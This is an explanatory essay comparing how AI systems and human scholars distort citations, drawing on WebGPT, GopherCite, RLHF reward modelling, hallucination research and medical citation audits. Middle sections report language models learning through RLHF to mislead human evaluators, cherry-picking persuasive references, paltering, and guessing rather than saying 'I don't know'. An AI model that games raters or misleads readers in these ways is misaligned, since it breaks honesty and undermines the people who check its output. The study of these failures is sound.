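# How the evidence failures of AI systems differ from human citation distortion

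## Citation distortion, AI evidence and what makes a difference matter

Citation distortion is any use of citations that makes the support for a claim look stronger than, or different from, what its sources provide. Readers who don't open a source have to trust the writer's account of it, and scholars have abused that trust by misquoting, citing selectively and occasionally inventing sources. They have also developed checks on one another, such as peer review, published corrections and loss of reputation. Language models, the AI systems that produce text by predicting it, now supply citations and quotations with their answers. People often use the scholarly record to predict how these systems will mislead users, and expect the same checks to work. How far that reasoning holds depends on why the errors arise in each case and why each check has worked on people.

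### How scholars distort citations

One example illustrates all the human failures. Suppose researchers have run ten trials to test whether a herbal tea lowers blood pressure. Three found a drop and seven found no effect.

A reviewer who believes in the tea cites the three and leaves out the seven. This is selective citation, the scholarly form of cherry-picking, which means presenting accurate evidence for one side and omitting the evidence against it. Repeated citation can also amplify a finding even when nobody hides anything. Suppose a trial reports a drop in blood pressure, a review article cites the trial, and twenty later papers cite the review. A reader who counts papers finds twenty-two in favour of the tea, but only one of them measured blood pressure. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced both failures through 242 papers on a single claim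 about a muscle disease.

A quotation error is a citation of a real source that does not support the accompanying statement, whether or not the author quotes the source literally. An author might cite one of the trials for the claim that the tea prevents strokes, when the trial measured only blood pressure. Quotation out of context uses the source's exact words but leaves out text that changes their meaning. If the trial report reads "The tea lowered blood pressure in every patient until we replaced the faulty monitor", an advertisement can quote just the first eight words. A fabricated reference is a reference to a work that does not exist, such as an invented 2011 article by "Harlow and Pike".

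These failures take very different amounts of work to catch. A search for the title will usually expose Harlow and Pike. A checker has to read the trial to catch the stroke claim, and at least one sentence past the quotation to catch the advertisement. Amplification shows up only when a checker follows the citations back to the data. Selective citation is even harder to catch, because the checker has to know about seven trials that the review never mentions.

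AI systems can fail in the same outward ways. The AI counterpart of a quotation error is an unsupported citation, in which the system cites a real source for a claim that the source does not support. A verified quotation, a term with no close scholarly equivalent, is one that software has matched word for word to its source. This rules out altered wording, but the advertisement for the tea would still pass.

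### How language models came to show their evidence

Developers build an AI assistant in stages, starting with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next. It can produce something that looks like a reference because its training text was full of references, but prediction alone doesn't check whether the work exists.

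Post-training covers the later stages, which turn the base model into an assistant. One common recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, runs like this:

1. Developers collect good answers and train the model to predict them. This is imitation training.
2. Raters, the people whose judgements developers use to train or test a system, compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score.
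3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where imitation training left it.

The scores have a definite meaning in WebGPT, a question-answering system that OpenAI built on its GPT-3 model and that Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, described. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater prefers A is

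1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. The formula predicts what a rater will prefer, given what the rater can see, and includes no term for truth.

Developers can also skip the third step and instead have the model write, say, 64 answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Nakano and colleagues got their best results this way. Both methods select for approval, meaning a favourable judgement from a rater or a reward model, and an approved answer may still be wrong.

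That gap is why developers wanted models to cite. Raters often cannot tell whether an answer to a factual question is right, and finding out may take expertise as well as time. Nakano and colleagues therefore had the model collect its own references, so that raters could judge how well a claim matched its sources without doing their own research. The citations were meant first for the people grading the model, though readers could use them too.

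WebGPT used a text-only web browser in which it could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote from the page. When it tried to quote a passage, software looked for the wording on the current page and, if it was there, stored it with the page's title and domain name. The model then wrote a paragraph-length answer from the stored extracts. For imitation training, Nakano and colleagues gathered about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser to answer questions, mostly from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. They also gathered about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers.

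Raters took around ten minutes per comparison. In the full procedure, they read each answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well the references supported each claim, and then said which answer was more useful overall. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. For most of the project, the intermediate steps were optional in nine comparisons out of ten, and only the overall verdict was used in training. The reward model was therefore trained on a judgement that mixed support with coherence and usefulness. On that overall judgement, raters preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

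Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even where those references do not fairly reflect the evidence. They reported early signs of the problem, but their example was WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question, which does not measure how many sources it omitted. They also worried that citations made the answers look more authoritative and that users would rely on them too heavily.

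Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe GopherCite, a DeepMind system built on Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters. They supplied the model with pages from Google Search, and each response consisted of an answer and one supporting quotation. To get training data, they prompted Gopher with a few examples and had raters pick out the good responses rather than write demonstrations themselves. After training on those responses, the largest model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time on new material. To guarantee exact wording, they used software around the model to restrict quotations to text from the retrieved page.

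Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in conversation, and whether the quotation supported it. To count as support, the evidence had to "be sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Raters' instructions were to use no outside tools and to assume that Wikipedia, given as the source of the quotations, was always correct. The rating screen showed the page's title but no web address. A rater who knew that an answer was false could still mark it down. Menick and colleagues likewise gave the reward model the chosen quotation without the rest of the document, so a qualification in the next paragraph could not lower the score.

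Raters judged the system's best responses both plausible and supported for 80% of a filtered set of short factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. Menick and colleagues then tested the system on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions chosen to draw out common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported when they could see the quotations, but only 22.2% of the same answers truthful and informative when the quotations were replaced with a list of trusted correct answers. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for example, the system answered "wings" and accurately quoted a real page about the company's slogan.

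Those questions are traps, so the 22.2% figure does not estimate how often GopherCite misled people on ordinary questions. It does establish that the share of answers these raters judged to be supported can be much higher than the share that are true. Menick and colleagues attribute part of the gap to rating data that had not covered jokes, metaphors and fiction; the raters' comments suggest that they could see the claims were not literally true. They attribute another part to the format. Hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow, so a system that must quote something has little to quote for the true answer.

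They made a more modest claim about cherry-picking than the WebGPT team did, saying that quoting evidence "does not rule out" it. Their example was a study that looks convincing to someone who has not heard that several other studies failed to replicate it. They added that a single quotation is sometimes not enough, since some claims need several pieces of evidence or an argument connecting them. Both teams suggested debate as a remedy, in which a second model looks for evidence against the claim.

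Much larger and more capable models have since replaced GPT-3 and Gopher, so the error rates from 2021 and 2022 are a poor guide to systems in use today. The design of the two systems is still relevant because, in both, the model chose the evidence that a person would then use to judge it.

### When a human precedent transfers

Predicting AI failures from human ones is arguing by analogy, and philosophers have studied what makes such arguments good or bad. Counting similarities is not enough to tell, because some similarities have no bearing on the conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains. For example, "has the same colour as" and "has the same length as" have the same logical properties, but the fact that swans of the same colour flock together is no reason to expect lines of the same length to occur in groups.

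The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in an analogy. Horizontal relations are similarities between two domains, such as the resemblance between a scholar's footnote and a chatbot's. Vertical relations connect features within one domain, as carelessness connects to error. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, and she rejected an analogy once the second domain was found to lack a property essential to the first. Physicists had reasoned fruitfully about heat as if it were a fluid, but on Hesse's view that analogy failed when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

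Her conditions are a little too strict. Metal points attracted electricity in the laboratory, and Benjamin Franklin predicted that they would attract lightning too. He had a long list of properties that lightning and electricity shared, but no known cause linking them. What counts as essential also depends on the argument someone wants to make. Paul Bartha's later account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, keeps the core of the idea. It requires a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the known similarities and the feature to be carried over, and no critical difference that would break that connection in the new case.

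For citations, this means that a human precedent, whether a prediction about errors or a method of catching them, transfers to AI only if the feature that made it work is also present in the AI case. If that feature is missing, the human record is no longer evidence that the precedent applies to AI. A check might still work on AI output for some other reason, but someone would have to show that using AI output.

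An old reviewer's trick is to treat a misspelt reference as a warning. The misspelling does no harm in itself, but carelessness causes both misspelt references and misread sources. In an invented example, one citation in five comes from a careless author. Careless authors misspell 30% of their references and misread 30% of their sources, while careful authors do each 5% of the time. If the two mistakes are independent within each group, a citation picked at random has a 10% chance of resting on a misreading. Among misspelt references, 60% come from careless authors and the chance of a misreading is 20%, so a reviewer who checks these finds, on average, twice as many misreadings as one who checks the same number of citations at random.

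Checking cited titles for errors would not reveal whether WebGPT had misread a source. The software recorded the page's title and domain name, while the model read the extracts and wrote the answer, so a misreading could not introduce an error into the title. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT's remaining false statements were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information, which can occur even when the title is correct. The check might work better on a model that writes references from memory, since patchy knowledge of a paper could plausibly garble both its title and its findings, but this is an untested guess.

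### Four claimed differences

People who doubt the comparison between AI systems and human scholars point to four differences. Each, if real, would remove a feature that some human precedent depends on.

The first supposed difference is what causes the errors. People distort citations through haste, carelessness, ambition or attachment to a theory, while AI errors supposedly come from training that favours whatever wins approval. If so, clues that work by revealing a careless or partisan author would be less reliable for AI errors.

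Some people also say that AI errors are harder to notice. The prose is fluent, the references are well formed and the quotations may be exact, so readers see fewer of the surface flaws that would prompt them to check.

The claim about scale and speed starts from the fact that one AI system can write far more citations than any scholar, and faster than anyone can read them. The claim also concerns correlated errors, which recur together because the outputs share a model, training data or method. Scholars who misread a paper may do so in different ways, but thousands of answers from one model may all contain the same misreading. Readers could then mistake the agreement between those answers for independent confirmation.

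The last claimed difference is accountability. A scholar has a reputation and a career to lose, and an editor can demand an explanation or a retraction. Because a model has no career to lose, any penalty for its errors has to fall on a person or an organisation, perhaps the developer or the user who passed the citation on. The penalty deters errors only if that party can do something to prevent them.

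## Why selection for approval should produce different errors

The claim that AI citation errors have a different cause rests on the gap between approval and correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe that gap with three rewards, each of which assigns a number to an answer. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

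R*, or "R-star", is correctness, which is what developers really want. Establishing it usually takes several experts working without a time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training. R-human is the judgement of individual people working in limited time. They take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. R-train is the automatic substitute for R-human that training optimizes, usually a reward model's score. Because a reward model learns from human judgements, it inherits their weaknesses.

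For a citation, R* would come from an expert who had read the whole source and knew the rest of the literature. R-human would come from a rater with ten minutes and an extract, and R-train would be the reward model's prediction of that rater's verdict.

Some of the changes that raise R-train also raise R*, such as citing a more relevant study. Others exploit a weakness in the score. Wen and colleagues argue that if people share that weakness, R-human will also rise while R* stays the same. If people don't share it, they will spot the failure quickly. For example, an earlier summarising model scored well on an automatic measure of overlap with reference summaries by producing barely readable text. Misleading people is harder, because the model never receives R-human directly during training and has to learn something that raises R-human as well as R-train. Wen and colleagues reported an experiment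 in which a model learned to do this, but a later replication failed.

### What selection does to a check

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 citations, of which 200 are wrong. A rater's quick check passes 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so 640 right and 60 wrong citations get through. If training kept only those 700, the error rate would fall from 20% to about 8.6%, and readers would be better off. But while the quick check caught 140 of the original 200 wrong citations, or 70%, a reader who repeated it would catch none of the remaining 60, because they have already passed it.

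That example treats the citations as fixed, but training also changes what the model writes. At the start, the check passes 70% of all citations. That rate would rise to 80% if the model stopped making mistakes. It would also rise to 80% if one citation in five were still wrong but the wrong ones had come to look as good as the right ones. A developer who watched only the approval rate could not tell these outcomes apart, even though correctness has not improved in the second.

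Real training doesn't discard every failure, the reward model predicts raters imperfectly, and readers notice different things. Some wrong citations that a quick check could catch will therefore still reach readers. The check should lose part of its value, but how much would have to be measured.

The example also suggests which checks should hold up. The value of a second check, applied after training, is

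P(second check rejects the citation | the citation is wrong and passed the first check).

This probability is zero if the two checks are identical, and unchanged by training if they fail for unrelated reasons. For example, if reading the full source exposes 90% of wrong citations, however convincing the extract looks, it would have caught 180 of the original 200 and still catches 54 of the remaining 60. So a check should remain useful to the extent that it uses information the training signal did not.

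For a GopherCite answer, new information would include the paragraph after the quotation, which the reward model never received as input, and the results of a search for contrary studies. The raters had already judged whether the quotation sounds as if it supports the answer, so that is not new information.

A new person checking an answer doesn't necessarily bring new information. In the programming half of their experiment, Wen and colleagues found wrong programs that passed tests the evaluators had written themselves. Training had never used these tests, but they were the same simple sort that the training reward relied on. Similarly, a reader who skims an extract as a rater did may miss the same errors.

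The prediction is also hard for users to apply, because they rarely know exactly what a developer rewarded, and developers can add a check to training at any time. If developers start penalising dead links, dead links should become rare. That would be an improvement, but passing a link checker would then be very weak evidence that the linked pages support the claims.

### Fabrication without a persuaded rater

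Invented references can be explained without assuming that they persuaded a rater. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes plausible falsehoods, which it calls hallucinations, to the statistics of pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, and to tests that reward guessing. One of its examples is effectively an invented reference. When asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, all gave a plausible wrong title and a wrong year, and two also named the wrong university.

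Their argument compares writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Take a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can sort them: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors that exist. Let err be the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_iiv the share of the test set that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

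err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text they make up. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down. A well-trained base model should therefore make errors at at least roughly twice the rate at which it missorts statements, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

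Missorting is unavoidable for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common it will be from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item would be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

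A base model may be able to write a well-formed reference to a work that doesn't exist because the format follows rules, while hardly any rules determine whether an obscure paper exists or what its year and volume number are. If so, a tidy reference is no longer a sign of care even before raters have seen any answers. Pretraining may therefore explain much of the lack of surface flaws that people often blame on approval training.

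The proof covers base models only. A system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors survive post-training because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of naming the right paper, a guess earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten widely used tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

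"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%. The paper accepts that web search reduces hallucinations, but under the usual scoring, guessing is still the best policy whenever the search doesn't settle the question.

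In this account, the grader has the right answer and gives an invented reference zero, so nothing selects for falsehoods that convince people. The errors should therefore differ from those produced by selection for approval. Guesses vary, as when Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Repeating a question may therefore expose a guess, but it is less likely to expose a real but misleading study that a model cites every time because raters liked that sort of evidence. Pretraining and guessing explain fabricated references well, while selection for approval better explains cherry-picking and unsupported citations that look sound in an extract.

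The two causes can also operate together. Kalai and colleagues note that several of the tests they reviewed use a language model as the grader, and that such graders may occasionally mark a bluff as correct, in which case the score again rewards approval.

Other evidence in the paper counts against a sweeping version of the approval argument, in which approval training makes citations worse across the board. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which learning from human preferences reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can often recognise those, so we would expect this result from the worked example, in which selection removes errors that the check can detect.

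Some AI errors are human errors passed on. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, points out that the framework defines truth only as membership in the range of documents that the training text comes from. For example, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. By that definition, a model that repeated a misquotation common in medical papers would make no error. Kalai and colleagues treat copied mistakes as a separate cause, which they call "garbage in, garbage out". The human record is a good guide to those mistakes because they came from it.

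### If nobody intended the false citation

Neither explanation requires an intention to deceive. People usually define a lie as an intentional falsehood that the speaker does not believe, and it is unclear whether current AI systems have beliefs in the relevant sense. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines an AI "lie" as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. The paper argues that the harm of a lie doesn't depend on what the system believed.

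They also suggest making the definition more precise by asking what the speaker would have said in different circumstances. A falsehood is a lie if, across many such cases, the speaker's statements would have depended heavily on what benefited the speaker and hardly at all on the facts. An experimenter could adapt this to citations by giving a model two versions of a study, one that supports a claim and one that refutes it. If the model cites both versions in support, the study's contents are not determining how it uses the citation. If the citation then changes when the experimenter changes what the reward model scores highly, approval probably determines it. This test would not require settling whether the model has a mind.

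By this test, an invented reference that comes from pretraining alone is an error but not a lie, since nothing selected it for anyone's benefit. A misleading citation that became common because it won approval could count as a lie.

Philosophers have mostly argued about a different word, "bullshit". In his essay *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is. In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he adds that the bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts, but necessarily misrepresents what he is up to. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in their paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply the idea to language models, which they say neither lie nor hallucinate. They separate "hard" bullshit, which requires an active attempt to deceive the audience about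 the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth.

Critics have challenged the argument. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees that a model can bullshit, in the sense of answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but argues that it need not, because suitable guardrails could build that assessment into the system. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”*, a post on a Springer Nature site, calls the attribution a category error, arguing that Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents capable of knowing things. *The Polite Liar* (2025) replies in effect that the concept needs no such agent, and that any process that rewards statements for seeming convincing, whatever their accuracy, would produce "bullshit without bullshitter".

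Fisher's point is the most useful one for citations because it shifts the question from the nature of language models to how a particular system works. The same model can be used in a system that writes references from memory or in one that looks up each reference before printing it. Indifference to truth is also too weak to predict much by itself, since an indifferent process might produce errors of every kind, including ones that any reader would notice. Selection for approval makes the convincing errors more common. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback was correlated with greater indifference to truth, on an index devised for the study, and with more "paltering", or true but misleading statements. Of the paper's categories, paltering is the closest to cherry-picking with verified quotations. The meaning of the correlation with indifference depends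 on how well the index measures it.

A missing intention changes how an investigator should work. Someone who suspects a scholar of inventing a source can look for a motive, ask for notes, and compare successive explanations, hoping that the scholar knows the truth and will let it slip. A model's explanation of why it cited a paper is another output of the same training, and may be as plausible and as wrong as the citation. Asking can still help, because Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' answers and internal activity carry some information about whether a statement is accurate. An investigator can use that information as a noisy measurement once someone has tested how often it is right.

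It also changes what a rule can require. Evans and colleagues note that legal penalties and social blame for lying often depend on an intention to deceive. They reject a rule that systems must say only what they believe, partly because nobody can reliably check an AI system's beliefs and partly because training might then reward the system for believing convenient falsehoods. They propose a rule against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. The system's reasons for making the statement are irrelevant. Responsibility would fall on the developer who built a system that did not reliably aim at truth, or on the person who instructed it to mislead.

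This rule clearly covers a fabricated reference if the system could have looked up the title. It would also cover many unsupported citations, but not cherry-picking. A model that cited only the three favourable trials of the herbal tea and described each one accurately would have stated no falsehood. Evans and colleagues say that AI systems should also avoid misleading people with true statements, but they consider that aim too vague for a precise standard. Their rule is therefore strongest against failures that readers can already check by searching or opening the source.

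### Selection in human science

Unintended selection also occurs in human science, according to Smaldino and McElreath (2016) in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*. They argue that scientific careers depend heavily on the number of papers published, so research habits that produce more papers spread, whether or not the findings are true. In their account, this can happen without anyone cheating or even noticing, because successful laboratories train more students and attract more imitators.

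They tested the logic with a simulation of 100 laboratories. Each has a power W, its chance of detecting a true effect, and a level of effort e, between 1 and 100, which it spends on avoiding mistakes. The chance that it reports an effect that isn't there is

W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

In the model, more effort lowers a laboratory's false-positive rate but also slows its work. New positive results always get published, and new negative ones never do. At each step, the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes. Then the most successful of another ten randomly chosen laboratories founds a new one, which copies its founder's methods with small random changes.

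In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. One new hypothesis in ten is true, so a laboratory that tests 1,000 of them will publish 80 true findings and 45 false ones. At the lowest effort, by the same formula, it would publish 80 true findings and 600 false ones. It would also start projects 1.6 times as often and so publish almost nine times as many papers in the same period. When Smaldino and McElreath held power fixed and let effort vary, effort fell and false findings increased.

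Replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it. Effort eventually fell to its minimum even in versions of the model where up to half of all studies were replications and the penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the reward for a new finding. When replication is common, careful laboratories can do better on average, but some careless ones escape detection by luck, and the highest-scoring laboratories are among them. Because the most successful laboratories have the most successors, these lucky ones pass on their careless methods. Keeping the highest-scoring of 64 answers, as WebGPT's developers did, carries a similar risk, because the chosen answer may have flaws that the scorer missed.

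Their evidence from real science is weaker. Across 44 reviews of work in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011, the average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, with no sign of improvement despite decades of complaints. Smaldino and McElreath call the evidence persuasive but not conclusive, and stress that many scientists do rigorous work and that publication counts are rarely all that matters. Neither their data nor their model covers citations, but the argument could easily extend to them. Reading every source takes time, so if reviewers rarely open the sources, groups that skip the reading will publish sooner.

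So selection without intent shapes both people and AI systems, but it acts more directly on the citations of AI systems. Hiring committees and journals select researchers and papers mostly for reasons unrelated to any particular footnote, so a careless footnote survives because nobody looked at it. GopherCite's raters judged the quotations themselves. WebGPT's raters gave broader verdicts, but even those put more direct pressure on each citation than a hiring committee does.

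Selection can also work faster in AI training. A research habit spreads over careers, as students leave to found their own groups, whereas a reward model can score dozens of answers to one question without waiting for a person. Scientific work is also judged by many editors, reviewers and committees, who disagree and have different blind spots, so a weakness in one reviewer lets some bad papers into one journal. But a single reward model may score every answer in a training run, and a weakness in it can affect everything the finished system writes.

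People can also tailor their evidence to win approval, which reduces the contrast with AI systems. A scholar can imagine what will convince a reviewer and choose her evidence accordingly, without going through thousands of rounds of selection. The herbal tea review that leaves out seven trials, for example, would pass a quick check. In such cases, the proposed difference in cause is mostly one of speed and of how many answers share one scorer's blind spots. The difference is much larger when a scholar misreads a paper because she is in a hurry, since nothing shaped her mistake to get past a reader. How much the human record can teach us about AI citations therefore depends partly on which kind of scholar produced most of the errors in it.

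## What audits of human papers show about the causes of distortion

People often attribute human citation distortion to careless or dishonest individuals, and most of the evidence that could test this comes from audits of published papers. Auditors usually set out to count errors rather than explain them. They take a sample of citations, read each source and judge whether it supports the statement attached to it. Most sort errors into two grades, which *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) illustrates with examples from a 1985 audit by De Lacey and colleagues. In a minor error, the claim still holds, as when an author wrote of "42 patients" but the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a major error, the source does not support the claim at all. For example, authors claimed that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's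 syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that contained nothing about the syndrome.

### How often citations fail to support the claim

Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 audits of medical journals, covering about 7,300 references. They estimated that 25.4% of references involved a quotation error and 11.9% a major one, though the individual audits ranged from 6.7% to 83%. Ten years later they added 18 audits, for a total of 46 audits and 32,074 citations. The new estimates were 16.9% for all errors and 8.0% for major ones.

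Nearly all of the drop between the 2015 and 2025 estimates comes from a change in how the error rate was calculated, not from more accurate citation. The 2015 estimate mostly divided errors by the number of references, while the 2025 estimate divided them by the number of citations, which is larger because a paper cites each reference about 1.56 times on average. If an auditor checks 100 references that are cited 156 times and finds 25 errors, the error rate is 25% per reference but only 16% per citation. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the original 28 audits by citation, they got 17.0%. They also found no trend across the whole set, which covers citations published from 1984 to 2022.

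The new method may overcorrect, which would make the error rate too low. In 22 of the 46 audits, the auditors had not reported how many citations they checked, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number from the average. The error rate was 12.7% in those audits and 21.5% in the others. If some auditors checked only one use of each reference, the estimate would include citations that nobody had examined. Baethge and Jergas describe their approach as conservative, and the true rate could well be somewhat higher than 17%.

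Auditors also disagree about what counts as an error. Some include indirect citations, in which an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from another source. In *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, Mogull (2017) separated these out where the data allowed and, using 15 audits, found errors in 14.5% of citations. A further 10.4% were indirect citations, which make the original evidence harder to find but may still state the claim accurately.

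Neither of these choices obviously explains the 25% error rate that Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, found in 250 randomly chosen citations from high-impact journals. The margin of error for a sample that size is about five percentage points either way, which still leaves the rate above 17%. Smith and Cumberledge may have judged citations more strictly, or general science journals may contain more errors. Strictness certainly affects how many minor errors are counted. Jergas and Baethge mention an audit in which two raters' agreement on minor errors scored only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

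Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, asked authors, who should know their own work best, whether it had been cited appropriately. They collected citations from five open-access publishers and emailed 127,928 corresponding authors, and the survey showed each one a paragraph that cited their work. Only 2,648 replied, about 2%, probably because spam filters blocked many of the invitations. Of those, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate, and the differences between disciplines were small enough to be chance.

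The survey's other answers help explain why audits disagree. About 24% of respondents said that the citing article oversimplified their work, but 44% of those people still considered the citation appropriate. Only 8.1% said that their article was unrelated to the statement or contradicted it. A strict auditor who counted every oversimplification could therefore have reported an error rate of 24% for these citations, and a lenient one 8%. The lower figure is close to the 8.0% for major errors in medicine, which is somewhat reassuring, but the survey had a low response rate, so the match may be partly luck.

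### One claim followed through 242 papers

Checking citations one at a time will miss selective citation. Greenberg, a neurologist, instead tried to collect everything in the medical literature about the claim that muscle fibres in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce beta amyloid and are injured by it. Beta amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. He searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, and found 242 papers in English that discussed whether beta amyloid or its precursors were present in the muscle of patients with inclusion body myositis. He extracted every statement about the claim and the 675 citations attached to those statements. He classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and each paper by whether it contained experimental data on the claim. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all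 those with data.

Of the ten papers with data on the claim, four supported it and six weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers came from one laboratory and had serious technical weaknesses, such as not reporting how many muscle fibres were affected. Three of the critical papers, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. Researchers found no affected fibres in 28 of these patients and five or fewer in the other seven, though a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers went to the four supportive ones.

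Greenberg then measured how much authority each paper had, using a method like those search engines use to rank web pages. The ten most authoritative papers all endorsed the claim. To see how much this depended on omission, he simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the equivalent critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then became authorities too. This suggests that the authors' omissions were enough to produce the claim's one-sided authority, though the result is not very surprising, since the simulation gave the critical papers the citations they had lacked.

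To measure amplification, he counted citation paths, which are chains of citations leading from one paper to another. If 20 papers cite a review that cites four studies, they create 80 two-step paths without anyone doing a new experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, while the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four review articles from one research group carried 95% of all the paths, and none of them reported its own data. The critical side ended with 21 citations and 28 paths, although nobody had published a rebuttal of the critical data.

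Greenberg also found quotation errors that made the evidence look stronger. One critical paper reported no beta amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients and only a "few fibres" containing it in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim, and over the next ten years those three citations led to 7,848 supportive citation paths.

He used the term "invention" for cases in which citations created a fact that no study had established. For example, the laboratory behind the supportive papers had suggested that beta amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. Later authors cited that suggestion as a finding that the protein appears before the other abnormalities. Of 37 citations for this idea, nine were to papers that did not address timing. In another form of invention, seven papers cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers, which made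 the claims look peer-reviewed.

The same habits appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and the agency released nine, apparently the most relevant ones. Eight of the nine contained citation bias or invention. Together, the proposals cited papers with data 23 times. Twenty of these citations were to the supportive papers, two presented a critical paper as supportive, and only one acknowledged critical evidence. One applicant justified the proposed research by calling the build-up of beta amyloid's precursor "an early event" and cited two papers for this. The first had offered it as a hypothesis, and the second had called it likely based on the first.

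Greenberg studied one claim in one small specialty and did not choose it at random, so we can't infer from his study how common such networks are. He also did no experiments to test whether the claim was true.

### Authors who copy references

Audits can show that a citation is wrong, but usually not whether the author opened the source. Simkin and Roychowdhury investigated this in *Read before you cite!* by studying misprints in citations to a famous physics paper. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, but only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Two people who look up the same paper are unlikely to make the same typing mistake, so most of the repeats probably came from copying someone else's reference list.

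Let T be the total number of misprinted citations and D the number of distinct misprints. At least T − D authors repeated an earlier mistake and so probably copied. If everyone else is given the benefit of the doubt, the share R of authors who consulted the original is

R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 23%.

This is an upper limit, because people who copy a reference can also mistype it. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a model in which each new author either consults the original, with probability R, or copies the reference from an earlier paper along with any misprint in it. In both cases the author may add a new misprint. With N citations in total, the model gives

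R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D) ≈ 22%.

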